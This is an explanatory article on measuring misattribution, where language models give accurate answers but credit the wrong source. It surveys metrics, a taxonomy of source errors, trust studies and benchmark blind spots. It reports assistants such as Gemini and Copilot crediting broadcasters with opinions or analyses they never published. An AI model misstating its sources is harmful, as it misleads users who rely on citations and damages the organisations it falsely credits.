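# Accurate content credited to the wrong source: how to measure misattribution by language models

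## Content and source as two separate things to measure

Large language models often give a source with their answers, as a link, a citation number, a region of a page, or just a name. This indication of where a statement comes from is the answer's *attribution*, and it can be wrong even when the statement is true. Suppose someone asks a search assistant for George Harrison's first solo album. The assistant correctly answers *Wonderwall Music*, from November 1968, but links to a web page about the Beatles' "White Album", which came out in the same month. That page contains nothing about a solo album by Harrison.

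An accurate statement credited to the wrong source is a *misattribution*. A reader who follows the link cannot confirm the statement, and anyone who copies the citation into a legal brief or an article passes on a reference that does not support the claim. Researchers have not agreed on a name for this error. In the *CiteVQA* test (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026), models answer questions about PDF documents and mark the region that holds the evidence. The paper calls the error "attribution hallucination". *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* (2026) classes it under "faithfulness", a term other researchers reserve for whether a model actually used the source it cites.

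Correct answers with faulty citations are not rare. In the test by Ma and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 87.1 out of 100 for its answers, but 59.0 when a response counted only if both the answer and the cited region were right. The New York Times asked the AI company Oumi to examine Google's AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries that appear with search results. More than half of the accurate summaries linked to websites that did not completely support them, according to the Times report carried by the Miami Herald.

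### How a source gets into an answer

A language model can answer from what training left in its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output. People loosely call this the model's memory. Alternatively, software can first fetch documents and place them in the model's input along with the question, an arrangement known as *retrieval-augmented generation*. Pang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Sourcing*, fit both cases into one expression:

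P(y | x, E, M, T, θ)

This is the probability that a model M, with parameters θ learned from training data T, produces the output y for a question x and a set of external documents E. If there are no external documents, E is empty, and any source in the answer must also come from the parameters.

A model given documents can still answer from what it learned in training. If its training data held hundreds of pages about the Beatles, it can answer the Harrison question correctly even when the page in its input is useless, and then cite that page. Ma and colleagues removed from their test every question that a model could answer without a document, which reduces this problem but does not fully eliminate it.

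*Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of producing citations. In generation-time citation, the model writes the text and the citation markers in one pass. In post-hoc citation, a separate step adds or checks the sources after the text is drafted.

Google's search features add source links after the model composes a response, according to *Attribution and Factuality in Search Generative AI Features*, Google documentation that Schwartz (2026) quotes at length in *Google Explains How Links Are Selected & Shown In AI Overviews*. Google's systems first rank pages for the query and pass snippets to the model, which may also run related searches. The model composes a response from these results and "then cites and links to the pages that support the information". Which supporting links a user sees depends on relevance, quality, clear layout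 and source diversity. A link therefore shows that Google's systems judge a page to support the text, rather than recording what the model drew on.

Developers who supply their own documents to Anthropic's Claude models get a more exact kind of pointer. Anthropic's *Citations* documentation explains that software splits each document into sentences, the model outputs citations in a standard format, and software converts these into quoted passages with locations. The documentation's example document reads "The grass is green. The sky is blue." The sample response gives "green" as the color of the grass and cites characters 0 to 20, the sentence about grass. If it cited characters 20 to 36 instead, the answer would still be right and the quoted words would still be real, but the citation would point to the sentence about the sky.

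Saxena and colleagues compared post-hoc citation, where a system adds citations after drafting an answer, with generation-time citation, where it cites as it writes. Two expert annotators from a university library checked 100 responses for each combination of method and dataset. The cited evidence backed every claim in 78% of post-hoc responses and 69% of generation-time ones. Retrieval made a bigger difference than timing. On FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, it raised a combined score for citation quality from 27% to 77% for generation-time methods. Nearly all of these results come from one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, so the percentages are a poor guide to current assistants. The measure behind the 78% and 69% is called "answer correctness", although the annotators checked whether the cited evidence backed each claim.

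### What it means for a source to support a statement

A cited source *supports* a statement if a reader could conclude the statement from that source alone. The idea comes from Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021). *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* provides a test for it: a cited passage P supports a statement s if an ordinary reader would affirm the sentence "According to P, s" at the level of confidence the evaluator has chosen.

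The passage need not contain the statement word for word. In one of their examples, a Wikipedia paragraph gives Harrison's date of birth, 25 February 1943, and the month *Wonderwall Music* came out, November 1968. The paragraph supports the statement that he was 25 when the album was released, since the reader only has to subtract. If the model wrote just "he was 25 years old", the evaluator first has to use the conversation to fill in who "he" was and when he was that age.

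In one hard case from Rashkin and colleagues, a passage lists running times of 178, 179 and 201 minutes for three films, and the model writes that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy lasts 558 minutes. The sum is right, but the reader has to know that these three films make up the trilogy. Rashkin and colleagues consider the case hard because such background knowledge varies from person to person. Judging a claim by "that source alone" therefore always leaves room for some common knowledge, and two careful evaluators may allow different amounts of it.

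A source can also support a false statement, as when a model copies an error from a page. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately avoid judging whether a statement is factual, and leave the quality of the source to other measures.

A cited page can be on the right topic without supporting the claim. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) gives the example of a deliberately flawed claim that a Taylor series is a *finite* sum of terms, cited to an online calculus textbook. The link works and the book is about calculus, but a Taylor series is in general an infinite sum, so no careful reader of the book would come away with the claim. The same problem occurs in ordinary output. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) tested 14 models on writing research reports with citations and found that the links almost always lead to working pages on the right topic, but the specific claims may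 lack support nearly half the time.

The *judge*, who decides these questions, may be a person or another language model. Judging content and judging support take different materials. To judge content, the judge compares the answer with a reference answer, here *Wonderwall Music*, and can ignore the link. Judging support requires the statement and the cited page, but no reference answer. In *SEVA* (2026), a system for training such judges, the prompt contains a claim and a source, followed by the question "Is this claim attributable to the source?" In one example, the claim is that a study involved 500 participants from 12 countries, but the source describes 500 volunteers from 8 nations. The correct verdict is "Not Attributable" because the number of countries is wrong, even though the number of people matches.

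Human judging under the rules of Rashkin and colleagues is called AIS, short for "attributable to identified sources". *On Synthesizing Data for Context Attribution in Question Answering* (2025) describes the automatic version, AutoAIS, as a score from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one text follows from another. Human and automatic judges both make mistakes, and an evaluator has to measure those too.

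Half of the claim about the 500 participants had support, so the verdict on it also shows why the amount of text judged at once matters. A long answer may contain a dozen statements, some supported and some not, and *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* (2026) points out that a single verdict on the whole response cannot separate them. Most work on attribution therefore judges one sentence or claim at a time.

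### The four outcomes

Two yes-or-no judgments per statement give four possible results. In the table, a wrong source is one that does not support the statement. A source can also be wrong in subtler ways, for instance if it repeats a finding that someone else originated. Determining whether the model used the source at all requires separate tests.

| | Cited source supports the statement | Cited source does not support it |
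|---|---|---|
| **Content accurate** | Right on both counts: *Wonderwall Music*, with a link to a Harrison biography that names it as his first solo album | Misattribution: *Wonderwall Music*, with a link to the page on the "White Album" |
| **Content false** | Error taken from the source: a 1970 album, with a link to a fan page that wrongly lists it as his first | Wrong on both counts: a 1970 album, with a link to the page on the "White Album" |

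When an answer's content and source are both right, the user can check the content by reading the cited page. In a misattribution, the content is true but the user cannot confirm it from that page, and may well conclude that it is false. When both are wrong, anyone who opens the link can see that the page does not support the answer.

Checking the citation makes a false statement look better when the source supports it. Google had a well-known case in May 2024 with the query "How many rocks should I eat?" Hardly anyone had written seriously about the question, but a geological software provider had republished satire about it on its website. In its *AI Overviews* post, Google wrote that the overview "faithfully linked" to that site. Someone checking only whether the source supports the answer would pass it, so catching the error requires checking the content too. The same is true of an answer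 that accurately repeats false content from a fabricated website. The ProPublica reporter Elliott (2026), in *How Google and AI Nearly Made a Seasoned Reporter Spiral*, described a feedback loop involving a real company's fictional website and unreliable answers from Google's search engine.

Misattribution is therefore separate from factual error. Correcting the Harrison example means changing only the link, whereas if the album were wrong, the sentence would have to change whatever source it linked to.

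Misattribution also differs from giving no source. An accurate answer without a citation may be hard to check, but it does not send the reader to the wrong source. Citations can be missing even in systems built to provide them. Anthropic, for example, tells developers to check that each extracted value has at least one citation, because the software does not guarantee it. An evaluator should count uncited answers separately, since a model could otherwise lower its count of wrong sources by citing less.

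An invented source is a reference to an article, case or web page that does not exist. A catalog search is often enough to expose one, whereas someone has to read a real page to find that it doesn't support a claim. *An Expert-grounded benchmark of General Purpose LLMs in LCA* (2025), which tests models on life cycle assessment (the study of a product's environmental effects from raw material to waste), recorded invented and irrelevant sources separately. Expert reviewers drew boxes around every citation, using different colors for correct and relevant citations, documents that do not exist, real but irrelevant documents, and documents they could not open. But the benchmark's score divides the correct citations by all the citations given, which merges the invented with the irrelevant again. Saxena and colleagues likewise count fabricated citations and real ones from outside their reference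 collection together as "citation hallucination". Figures like these don't show how often a model cited a real source wrongly.

### A worked example with 200 answers

The numbers in this example are invented, and later sections reuse them. An evaluator asks a search assistant 200 factual questions. Each answer contains one statement and cites one page, and every cited page opens. A judge checks whether the statement matches a reference answer and, separately, whether the cited page supports the statement.

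| | Page supports the answer | Page does not support it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Accurate** | 119 | 51 | 170 |
| **False** | 18 | 12 | 30 |
| **Total** | 137 | 63 | 200 |

Four figures come out of this table:

- *Content accuracy* is the share of answers that are true: 170 of 200, or 85%.
- *Overall support* is the share whose cited page backs them, true or not: 119 + 18 = 137 of 200, or 68.5%.
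- The *joint score* is the share of all answers in which both the content and the source are right: 119 of 200, or 59.5%.
- The *misattribution rate* is the share of accurate answers whose stated source is wrong: 51 of 170, or 30%.

The misattribution rate excludes the 30 false answers. Dividing the 51 misattributed answers by all 200 answers instead gives 25.5%, which is also a valid rate, so readers need to know the denominator to interpret a published figure. The joint score is the accuracy multiplied by the share of accurate answers that have a good source (0.85 × 0.70 = 0.595).

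A failed citation is weak evidence that an answer is false. Of the 63 answers whose cited page does not support them, 51 (81%) are accurate, so a user of this assistant who rejected every answer with a bad link would reject mostly accurate ones. The share is not much higher, at 87%, among the 137 answers whose page does support them.

Accuracy and overall support alone don't determine the joint score either. With the same 170 accurate answers and 137 supporting pages, suppose all 30 false answers have a supporting page. Then only 107 answers are right on both counts, and the misattribution rate is 63 of 170, or 37%. If none of the false answers has one, 137 are right on both counts and the rate falls to 33 of 170, or 19%. An evaluator who scores content on one set of answers and citations on another can't tell these two cases apart, so each answer has to be scored on both.

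## Deciding what counts as a wrong source, and how serious it is

Checking only whether a source supports a statement misses some misattributions. An assistant can link to a page that supports a statement but name the wrong speaker, or credit a newspaper with a news agency's report. The table divides wrong sources into six kinds, with an invented example of each and a rule for recognizing it.

| Kind of wrong source | Example | Decision rule |
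|---|---|---|
| The source does not support the statement | *Wonderwall Music*, with a link to a page on the "White Album" | Read the cited page alone. If a reader could not conclude the statement from it, the source is wrong. |
| The source supports only part of it | "*Wonderwall Music* came out in November 1968", with a link to a page that gives the year but no month | Split the statement into separate facts. Unless the page covers all of them, record partial support. |
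| Right document, wrong passage | A citation to page 40 of a Harrison biography, on his school years, when the album comes up on page 210 | Judge only the passage that the citation points to. |
| A copy credited in place of the original | "According to" a newspaper that reprinted a news agency's obituary of Harrison | Look for a credit line on the page. If it names another origin, the answer should name that origin too. |
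| Wrong speaker, author or publisher | A remark by Harrison credited to Paul McCartney, with a link to the right interview | Check every name in the answer separately from the link. |
| A supporting source that the model did not use | A good Harrison biography, attached to an answer the model gave from its training | Reading cannot settle this. Run the question again with the source changed or removed. |

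One answer can have several of these faults at once, so it is best to judge each link and each name on its own.

### Pages that fall short of the statement

A page that does not support a statement may either not address it or contradict it. *Can LLMs Evaluate Complex Attribution in QA?* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of the first case. The answer correctly names James and Oliver Phelps as the actors who played Fred and George Weasley in the Harry Potter films, but the cited passage is about Chris Rankin, who played another of the brothers, and does not mention the Phelps twins.

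An accurate statement can also have a source that contradicts it. Yue, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Evaluation of Attribution by Large Language Models*, call a reference "extrapolatory" if it contains too little information and "contradictory" if it conflicts with the answer. In one of their test cases, the answer correctly names Paul as the apostle with a thorn in his side, but the researchers had altered the cited passage to name John. Contradiction should have its own label because a reader who believed the passage over the answer would end up with a false belief, which is worse than finding nothing.

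Partial support is harder to classify. Hu and colleagues give the example of an answer saying that Heath Ledger played Patrick in *10 Things I Hate About You*. The cited passage lists Ledger among the film's stars but does not connect him with the character. The answer is correct, and a reader of the passage would only have left to confirm which character he played.

How an evaluator counts partial support can decide the result. *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a test of AI agents on unsolved biomedical questions, graded 3,342 real citations that DeepSeek-V4 produced. The cited paper fully supported the claim in 41.2% of cases, partly supported it in 45.8%, and did not support it in 13.1%. If partial support counts as right, 87% of the citations pass, but if it counts as wrong, only 41% do. The judge, another language model, read only titles and abstracts, so the full text may fully support some of the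 claims graded as partly supported. Reporting all three figures is safest.

Citing the wrong passage of the right document matters most where citations are precise, as in law. In *Is this Citation on Point?*, Verma (2026) altered real citations from US court opinions and legal briefs. Some alterations changed only the page, such as from "500 U.S. at 105" to "500 U.S. at 112", which is in the same opinion but may concern a different legal issue. Fourteen model configurations then judged whether the cited text supported the claim. They caught 93–100% of citations to a different case, but in court opinions they caught only 37–61% of citations to the wrong page. They missed the others because the page was on the right topic.

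For these citations, Verma gave the models only the text of the cited page. A model given the whole opinion could find the supporting passage on another page and accept the citation. The text to judge therefore depends on the citation. It is the cited page if the citation gives a page number, and the whole web page if it gives only a link.

### Credit given in words

News answers often name a source in the sentence itself ("according to..."), and the name can be wrong even when the link is right. The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, published a classification of such errors, the *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025). It draws on a study in which 22 broadcasters evaluated more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Under inaccurate or misleading source attribution, it lists three failures:

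- *Inaccurate claim about source availability.* The assistant wrongly states that an organization has published nothing on a topic. Perplexity did this to the Portuguese broadcaster RTP when asked why people hate Tesla.
- *Inaccurate or unverifiable sourcing claim.* The assistant names an organization as its source but provides no link to it. Gemini credited CBC News with several statements about the Los Angeles fires, but none of its five links led to CBC. The Canadian broadcaster's evaluators could not find the statements in its coverage, apart from interviews with experts.
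- *Incorrect attribution of secondary/syndicated content.* Perplexity wrote "According to RTBF" about articles that the Belgian broadcaster had taken almost entirely from news agencies, and whose bylines named the agency as well.

These categories only partly match the six kinds in the table. The syndication error is crediting a copy instead of the original. An unverifiable sourcing claim names the wrong publisher if the organization never published the statement, and is a missing citation if it did. A false claim that RTP has no coverage doesn't attribute anything to a source, so an evaluator should count it as a content error.

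The toolkit also places several kinds of misattribution outside its three categories on source attribution. It has a separate heading for sources that do not contain the claim, and it puts quotes credited to the wrong speaker under direct quotes and opinions credited to the wrong holder under the distinction between opinion and fact. Anyone who uses only the three categories will miss most of the errors in the table above.

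When a model names the wrong speaker, a judge could count the mistake as a factual error as well as a misattribution. For example, ChatGPT quoted a description of Ukraine's minerals deal as "balanced and fair" and attributed it to President Zelensky. The words came from Yulia Svyrydenko, then the economy minister, and the cited page correctly credited her. The claim that Zelensky said this is false, but the quoted words and the link are right. To avoid counting the error twice, the evaluator can check the quoted words as content and the speaker's name only as attribution.

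None of these checks will detect failures of *citation faithfulness*, where the cited source supports the statement but played no part in producing the answer. Such a source is just as useful to a reader who only wants to confirm the statement.

### Hard cases

Even with these rules, strict and lenient standards lead to different judgments in some cases. Either standard can be reasonable if the evaluator chooses it before scoring and publishes the choice with the result.

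Some claims need several sources. Suppose an answer states that Harrison was 25 when *Wonderwall Music* came out, and cites one page for his date of birth and another for the release date. Neither page alone supports the age. Yue and colleagues judge each citation separately, and under this strict rule both fail. Under a more lenient rule, the pages are taken together and both pass.

More often, several pages repeat the same fact. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026), an audit of Google's AI Overviews on health questions, counts a statement as supported if any one of its cited pages backs it. This shows whether a persistent reader could confirm the statement, but an assistant can pass with one good link and nine useless ones. Judging every link reveals the useless ones. Gemini, for example, gave a source for each of 11 bird flu symptoms, mostly separate pages from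 the US Centers for Disease Control, although one of those pages covered all the main symptoms. The toolkit treats that as a fault.

*Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a test that avoids both problems. The cited pages together should support the whole sentence, and each page should contribute to that support. This test would accept the two pages on Harrison's age and reject the nine useless links.

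Few readers need a source for common knowledge, such as the fact that Paris is the capital of France. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026), a study of systems that write research reports, uses a lenient rule. A language model first decides whether each sentence needs a citation, and the evaluation excludes those that don't, which keeps trivial sentences from dominating the score. A strict rule requires support for every factual sentence, which is safer when readers differ in what they know.

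If the assistant gets to apply the lenient rule, it could excuse almost any missing source by calling the fact well known. When the Dutch broadcaster NOS asked whether Türkiye is in the EU, Gemini provided no links to NOS articles, saying the answer was "widely known". The exemption for well-known facts should cover only missing citations. If Gemini had linked to an unrelated article, the link would have been wrong however well known the fact was.

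A strict rule fails any cited page that the judge cannot open, such as one behind a paywall, since many readers cannot open it either. The toolkit follows this rule and lists an answer that cited the paywalled statistics site Statista as an example of poor sourcing. A lenient rule sets such cases aside. Agnoli and colleagues call a statement "indeterminate" if they failed to retrieve at least one cited page and none of the pages they could read supports the statement. The strict rule suits a test of how useful the links are to the public, while the lenient one is fairer for testing whether the assistant chose its sources correctly.

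The choice changes the misattribution rate. Suppose that 17 of the 51 misattributed answers in the example of 200 had failed only because a paywall blocked the source. The strict rate would still be 51 of 170, or 30%, but the lenient rate, which excludes those 17 answers, would be 34 of 153, or 22%. Published formulas are not always clear on this point. *An Expert-grounded benchmark of General Purpose LLMs in LCA* describes its score as a share of the verifiable citations, but its formula counts all citations.

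If a page has changed since the assistant answered, the strict rule tests the live page, which is what a reader will find today. The lenient rule tests a copy saved at the time of the answer, so that later edits do not count against the assistant. The difference matters for documents that come out in new editions. Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, audited 606 instances in which an automatic checker had rejected a claim as contrary to European heart guidelines. In 37 of them, the claim followed a different edition from the one the checker used.

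Suppose an assistant cites a news site that correctly reports a finding from a scientific paper. A lenient rule accepts the citation because the page supports the statement. The news report may also be easier to open and understand than the paper. A strict rule requires the assistant to cite the paper itself. The strict rule suits scholars and publishers, who care about credit, and anyone counting independent evidence, since five articles based on one agency dispatch count as one source.

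An acceptable secondary source can become a wrong one when a model names it as the origin of a claim. Copilot wrote that "an analysis by ZDFheute", a German news service, had found that climate change greatly increased the risk of forest fires around Los Angeles, but the claim came from Clair Barnes, a researcher at Imperial College London. A link to ZDF's report alone would have satisfied the lenient rule, but crediting ZDF with the analysis fails under both rules.

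### Is a wrong credit harmless when the content is true?

Someone who asks for Harrison's first solo album and reads *Wonderwall Music* has the right answer, even if the link leads to the wrong page. It is therefore fair to ask why the wrong link should count as a failure at all. There are several replies, some better than others.

One harm of crediting the wrong source is that the reader cannot check the answer, though few readers try. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) analyzed the browsing of 900 US adults who had agreed to install a tracking app. Researchers collected 68,879 different Google searches that these people made in March 2025 and ran them again in April to see which ones produced an AI summary; 12,593 did. People clicked on a link inside the summary in 1% of their visits to those pages. They clicked on an ordinary search result in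 8% of visits when there was a summary and 15% when there was not.

These figures are approximate. Pew recorded at most three links from each summary, although 88% of summaries cited three or more sources, so it may have missed some clicks. Google may also have shown a different summary in April than in March. The gap between 8% and 15% does not prove that summaries caused people to click less, because Google shows summaries more often for long queries and questions, and those searches may lead to fewer clicks anyway.

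Even if the true figure were several times higher than 1%, most readers of a misattributed summary would never notice the error. It mainly harms the few who follow the link.

Expertise doesn't help much in spotting citation errors either. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), specialists checking answers to scholarly questions rarely noticed invented citation details, such as wrong authors or dates. One noticed only because the error was in the expert's own name. When the researchers gave them a list of errors to look for, five of them found such details.

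Another reply is that citations make people trust an answer whether or not the sources are any good. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 303 people recruited online. Each participant asked ten questions of their own on a website and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The answers came from ChatGPT and were cut to three sentences. Participants saw no citations, one, or five. Some got the top Google results for the text of the answer, while others got random links taken from earlier participants' questions.

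Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five was not statistically significant. In a regression that controlled for age, education and other traits, citations raised trust by 0.394 points, and making them random lowered it by 0.268. Participants therefore trusted answers with random citations about 0.13 points more than answers with none.

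Ding and colleagues conclude that citations increase trust even when they are random, but a difference of 0.13 points is weak evidence for this. The regression does not test that difference directly. It also treats each person's ten ratings as if they came from ten different people, which probably makes the estimates look more precise than they are.

Participants checked citations in only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had them (9.77%), and a check meant only hovering over a citation number to see the web address. When people checked random citations, their average trust was 7.55, which was not significantly different from their trust in answers without citations. So even a glance at the address may be enough to remove the trust an irrelevant link adds. Real misattributions are harder to spot because, as *Cited but Not Verified* found, the links in AI-written reports nearly always lead to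 pages on the right topic.

Li and Aral (2025) provide firmer evidence from a larger experiment in *Human Trust in AI Search*. They recruited 4,927 people to represent the US adult population and showed them text from Google's AI Overviews on nine topics. Only some participants saw reference links, and the researchers made some of the links invalid. Links increased both trust and willingness to share the answer, and it made no difference whether they were valid. The increase was statistically significant for only three of the nine topics, including government policy on inflation. Both experiments rely on what people reported in a test, so the effect on real decisions could differ.

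In the Harrison case the added trust does no harm, because the answer is right. But the same assistant also attaches bad links to false answers, as it did for 12 of the 200 in the example, and readers who don't check will trust those more too. Misattribution is therefore a reason to distrust an assistant's citations in general, even if each accurate answer does no harm by itself. Yue and colleagues warn of a related danger, incorrect medical advice credited to a reliable source, but their warning doesn't answer the objection, because the advice itself is false.

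Wrong credit can also deprive the original source of recognition, as when a broadcaster is credited with a news agency's reporting. The size of this loss is unclear. So few people click on links that a wrong one probably diverts little traffic, and none of these studies measured the effect on a publisher's reputation or income.

The most convincing reply is that misattribution can harm the source that wrongly receives the credit. Gemini wrote that "critics, including SVT and other news sources" argued that Viktor Orbán's reforms had undermined Hungary's democratic institutions. SVT, the Swedish public broadcaster, had expressed no such opinion, and its evaluator called the answer "deeply troubling". The answer harms SVT equally whether or not the criticism is justified, and even if no one follows a link.

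The same thing happens in court. Verma reproduces an error from a real filing, which cited an existing case, *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg*, for a quotation about lawyers' duty to supervise. The quotation fits general legal principles but does not appear in the opinion. US lawyers have a professional obligation to verify that the authorities they cite support their claims, so stating the law correctly does not excuse a wrong citation. This argument is weaker for a plain link with no name or quotation, because such a link is a vaguer claim about what its publisher said.

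### Whether unsupported content is worse

Some researchers give more weight to errors of content. *Paper Reconstruction Evaluation* (2026), which compares AI-written papers with the originals, grades an incorrect number as a major contradiction and imprecise wording as a minor one. It counts reasonable additions as neutral. Hirsch and colleagues first test whether the material an agent received supports a sentence. They label unsupported sentences hallucinations and check citations only for the rest.

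There is a good case for treating wrong content as more serious than a wrong source. A wrong dose can injure a patient whatever source is cited, while a patient can still get the right treatment if the dose is correct and only the reference is bad. *Learning to Generate Answers with Citations via Factual Consistency Models* (2024) also warns that better citations don't make the content true.

The medical audit by Masimov and colleagues has evidence for both views. In 50 of the 606 rejected instances, the claim was correct according to another source and did not contradict the guidelines, and the researchers did not count these as hallucinations. Yet they consider the most clinically dangerous type of error to be "fabricated attribution", where an answer cites part of a guideline for content that is not there. This is probably because doctors act on a guideline's authority. Fabricated attribution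 was also among the rarest types, at 6 of 59 confirmed hallucinations. All 59 conflicted with the guidelines, so they do not show how dangerous it is to credit a correct claim to the wrong source.

*OpenBioRQ* treats a citation to the wrong paper as a failure to link a claim to its source, rather than a failure of reasoning. It found no detectable association between such citations and whether the answer was otherwise well grounded. Its main measure of citation quality is still whether the cited paper supports the claim, because readers follow the citation to check the claim.

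In a single answer, false content is usually a more serious error than misattribution, but misattribution still needs its own severity scale, based on what happens to the people who rely on the credit. Citing a syndicated copy instead of the original, or the wrong page of the right book, normally wastes some of the reader's time. If the cited page doesn't mention the claim, the reader can't use it to confirm the claim. The most serious cases are a page that contradicts a true statement, which can persuade the reader that the statement is false, and a false quotation, which can damage the person named. The grades must also depend on how the answer is used. A wrong page number is a nuisance in a music biography, but in a legal brief it can send the judge to a passage about a different point of law.

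## Why tests of factual accuracy do not register the error

A test of factual accuracy compares a model's answer with what the tester already knows to be true. The comparison has to ignore features such as wording and length, and it nearly always ignores the source too. The point at which it does so depends on the kind of test.

### Short answers

OpenAI relied on sources to check the answers in SimpleQA, its set of 4,326 short factual questions. As Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) explain in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, whoever wrote a question also had to link to a web page supporting the answer. A second person then answered the question independently. OpenAI kept the question only if the two answers matched and the sources came from at least two different websites.

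The grader is a language model that does not receive the links in an assistant's reply. Its prompt includes only the question, the reference answer and the answer under test. It marks an answer "correct" if the answer contains the reference answer and does not contradict it, "incorrect" if the answer contradicts it, and "not attempted" if the answer does neither. Suppose the question is about George Harrison's first solo album, and the assistant replies *Wonderwall Music* with a link to a page on the "White Album". The grader marks the reply correct because it contains the reference answer, and would do the same if the link went to a good biography or if there were no link.

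The grader does this job well. Wei and colleagues read 300 graded answers themselves and disagreed with it on two. The overall score then combines three counts:

F = 2c / (2c + 2i + n)

Here c is the number of correct answers, i the number of incorrect ones and n the number not attempted. An assistant with 170 correct answers and 30 incorrect ones scores 85%, regardless of which pages it links to.

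A source named in words is slightly different, because the grader reads it. The original SimpleQA prompt allows hedged answers only if they contain "no incorrect information", so a strict grader might object to a false credit, although it has nothing to check the credit against. The prompt in *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025), a cleaned-up version with 1,000 questions, settles this with the rule "Only the direct answer matters", and anything extra is harmless unless it contradicts the reference answer.

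In one of their examples, a model wrote that, according to official figures from the Association of Leading Visitor Attractions, exactly 2,111,532 people visited Edinburgh Castle in 2018. The reference answer is 2,111,578, and the new prompt accepts anything between 2,006,000 and 2,217,157, so the answer is graded correct. That tolerance is sensible for a visitor count. But the model also claimed to be repeating a published figure. If the association published the reference figure, the model misquoted it, and the grade doesn't reflect that error.

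*Cortex* (2026), a paper on moving information from a model's input into its parameters, has a shorter grading prompt for SimpleQA that may be stricter. The prompt counts an answer as incorrect if it "adds a false claim", and crediting the wrong source is a false claim. However, the grader receives only an answer extracted from the full response, and the extraction may already have removed the source.

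Haas and colleagues designed their version of SimpleQA to test what a model remembers without searching. A model working from memory has no page to cite, so the test isn't at fault for not checking sources. The problem arises when people use such questions to rate search assistants, as Oumi did with Google's AI Overviews. Haas and colleagues report that scores are nearly perfect once models can search, so accuracy on these questions hardly separates one search assistant from another, even though their sources may differ a lot.

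### Questions about a document

In document question answering, the model gets a text along with the question, and the answer should come from a specific place in that text. But many tests grade only the answer. If the document is a Harrison biography that discusses *Wonderwall Music* on page 210, a model that correctly names the album gets full marks even if it cites page 40 or answered from its training without using the book.

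Some tests don't let a model name its source. In one part of *Harmful Factuality* (2026), Li, Zhang and colleagues gave models a text and a question and told them to reply with just a name. They first checked that a model could answer a question by comparing its reply with the reference answer. A model could pass that check from memory as easily as by reading the text. The CiteVQA test of Ma and colleagues avoids this problem by also asking for the region of the page that holds the evidence.

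### Long answers split into single facts

A biography or a report has no single reference answer. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) dealt with this in *FActScore* by breaking the text into "atomic facts", short statements with one piece of information each, and checking them one at a time. The score for a response y is the share of its facts that pass:

f(y) = (1 / |A|) × Σ 1[C supports a]

A is the list of facts, a is one fact from the list, and C is a source that the evaluator trusts, in this case Wikipedia. The bracket equals 1 if C supports the fact and 0 if it doesn't. "Supports" means something different here than in a citation check, because C is the same for every fact, whatever page the model cited.

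One of the three systems Min and colleagues tested, Perplexity, did provide citations, and it scored 71.5%, against 58.3% for ChatGPT. The citations were not a sign of accuracy, since 36.0% of the supported sentences had one and so did 37.6% of the unsupported ones. However, Min and colleagues only counted citations and did not report how often the cited pages backed the sentences.

SAFE, a 2024 method, replaced Wikipedia with Google searches. It can therefore confirm true facts that Wikipedia leaves out, but the checker still finds its own evidence.

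The same is true of DeepFact-Bench, a current test built from long research reports by AI agents. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) describe it in *DeepFact*. It contains 944 sentences from 20 reports. A sentence counts as supported if at least one source, whether or not the report cites it, backs the whole sentence and no equally credible source contradicts it. Their automatic checker reads the report, searches the web, summarizes the documents it finds and asks follow-up questions about each one before it gives a verdict. If a report cites the wrong paper for a real finding, the finding still passes if the checker locates the right paper.

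Huang and colleagues chose this deliberately. A check limited to the cited sources misses every sentence without a citation, and a cited paper may itself be outdated or disputed. Both are good reasons to look beyond the citations when testing whether a report is true, but the result does not show whether the citations were right.

### What happens to "according to"

Suppose an answer contains the sentence "According to the biography, *Wonderwall Music* came out in 1968." The step that splits text into facts could drop the first four words and leave only the date to check. If it keeps them, the checker has to check whether the biography gives that date.

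Whether a model attributes a statement can decide whether the statement is marked as supported. Perplexity wrote as fact that the actor Chadwick Boseman's achievements would prove as heroic as his characters'. Wikipedia has the same sentence, but as a quotation from Steve Rose, a writer for *The Guardian*. Min and colleagues give Perplexity's sentence as an example of an unsupported fact, because it is an opinion. Wikipedia would have supported the sentence if Perplexity had attributed it to Rose.

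Published instructions for splitting text treat such phrases in different ways:

- *FactReasoner* (2025) gives the splitting model eleven instructions, and none of them mentions attribution. The model has to stay faithful to the paragraph and add nothing, but it can decide for itself whether the source belongs in the fact.
- *CREDENCE* (2026) requires the model to keep the reporting verb, so "the minister said" can't turn into a plain fact. A separate check looks for 27 reporting verbs, such as "said", "claimed" and "denied". A sentence that uses "according to" instead may slip past it.
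- *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) treats the attribution as something to check. "X says Y" is a fact about what X said, even if Y is speculation. A wrong name should therefore fail. But the rule doesn't require a separate check of Y, so an accurate report of a false statement can pass.

Huang and colleagues do not split sentences, and their rules for what can be verified also differ. They class a bare reference such as "(Smith et al., 2024)" as impossible to verify because it concerns formatting rather than truth, so a true finding followed by the wrong reference in brackets should still pass.

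When a sentence itself names a source, that name does count toward the sentence's accuracy. To test their human experts, Huang and colleagues swapped the names in a sentence that credited one finding about antibiotic resistance genes to Guo et al. and another to Forsberg et al., and labeled the result an error. In a real case, a report on HIV prevention said that 75% of US participants in the PILLAR trial preferred an injection to daily pills. Other trials had found similar preferences, but the expert marked the sentence as contradicted because PILLAR had not finished and the press release that the report cited doesn't mention it.

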